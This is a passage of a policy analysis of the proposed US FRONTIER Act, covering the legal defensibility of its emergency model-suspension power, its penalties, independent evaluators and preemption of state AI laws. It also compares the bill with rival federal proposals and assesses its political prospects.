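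The emergency power should survive a major questions challenge. Congress would expressly authorize the Secretary to suspend a frontier model, giving the clear authorization that the EPA lacked in *West Virginia*. The definitions and time limits also give far more guidance than the intelligible principle test has usually required. A judge reviewing a final order would ask whether it was arbitrary or contrary to law, so the developer would do better to attack gaps in the evidence than to challenge the Secretary's authority.

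A company that wanted to challenge a final order would have to do so in a separate case in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. If the government sued the company for violating the order, the company could not argue in its defense that the order was invalid.

The bill's rulemaking clauses give the Under Secretary less room. They direct the Under Secretary to set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks, so judges should accept reasonable choices about how to test models or protect their weights. But a rule requiring every developer to wait 60 days before release would probably fail. Under the bill, companies would explain how they decide whether to release a model, and officials would make that decision for them only in an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned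 in the tariff case that Congress uses distinctive words and limits when it delegates tariff powers, and a developer could make the same argument about suspensions.

Fines should not raise the problem the Supreme Court found in *Jarkesy*, because the government would have to sue for them in court. They could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation lasting a year. State attorneys general who sign up could also sue, which would help if the Justice Department chose not to, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause a state's case.

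The role of IVOs is also fairly safe legally. They are private, but the Under Secretary licenses them and the Secretary decides whether to stop a model. An IVO that finds an imminent risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours and cannot issue an order itself. If Congress made IVO recommendations binding, it should give the Under Secretary power to review them before they take effect.

### What would happen to the state laws

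The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also have overridden a California law requiring companies to disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported another early objection, from a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

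The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. The new version would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud. But the new version had no three-year limit, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

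The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill's own wording is less clear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A court might prefer the sponsors' reading, because otherwise the ban on enforcement would have little effect, but states and developers would probably spend years litigating the meaning of "new".

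The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would not need a federal safety framework for another year, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports. If the clause displaces the state laws, nobody could enforce a duty to publish a safety framework during that year. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

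The narrower clause won over several critics. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, and Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The consumer group Public Knowledge also supported the bill, saying, "The frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*).

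Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, still objects to the preemption clause. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also complains that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft had protected them. The complaint is slightly too broad, because the July bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. But the Under Secretary would not have to read the report, and the bill would not protect an employee whose company found out they had sent it.

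Supporters of preemption also have a reasonable case. Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road", and making a company meet three slightly different state definitions of the same incident adds work but little safety. Yet some variety among states has already been useful. New York let officials ask for more detail, Illinois added audits, and the sponsors of the federal bill adopted versions of both.

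### Other plans for the same powers

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed relying more on developers' legal responsibility for harm. Her bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, and would require them to assess risks regularly, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. A duty of care doesn't become outdated when models improve, but much of what it requires becomes clear only after someone has been harmed. A duty owed to users also may not protect people whom a user attacks.

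Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would let evaluators work without a license, and the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a model, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The court requirement would prevent another unexplained order like the one against Fable 5, but it would be slow if a dangerous bypass were spreading quickly. The FRONTIER Act's sequence of suspension first and court review afterwards is better, provided that Congress requires the review much sooner than the July text does. Without licensing, the government would not have to approve evaluators, but it would lose its best means of removing bad ones.

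A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress would make the largest decision itself, so voters would know whom to credit or blame for the ban. But the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and someone would have to test for those traits and settle disputes about them. Even a ban would therefore need expert officials, whom the proposed department would employ.

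### After the elections

In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI at once, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). That month LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

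The new Democratic majorities should help Trahan, who sits on that committee, but a bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. His officials have wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but in return they would have to accept limits on their own freedom to restrict models.

Preemption is therefore the bill's most disputed provision and probably its best chance of being signed. Democrats could offer to keep it in exchange for a funded office, whistleblower protection and a threshold that can be raised or lowered. Funding would be the hardest part of that bargain to enforce, because the preemption would be permanent while Congress would have to renew the office's funding every year.
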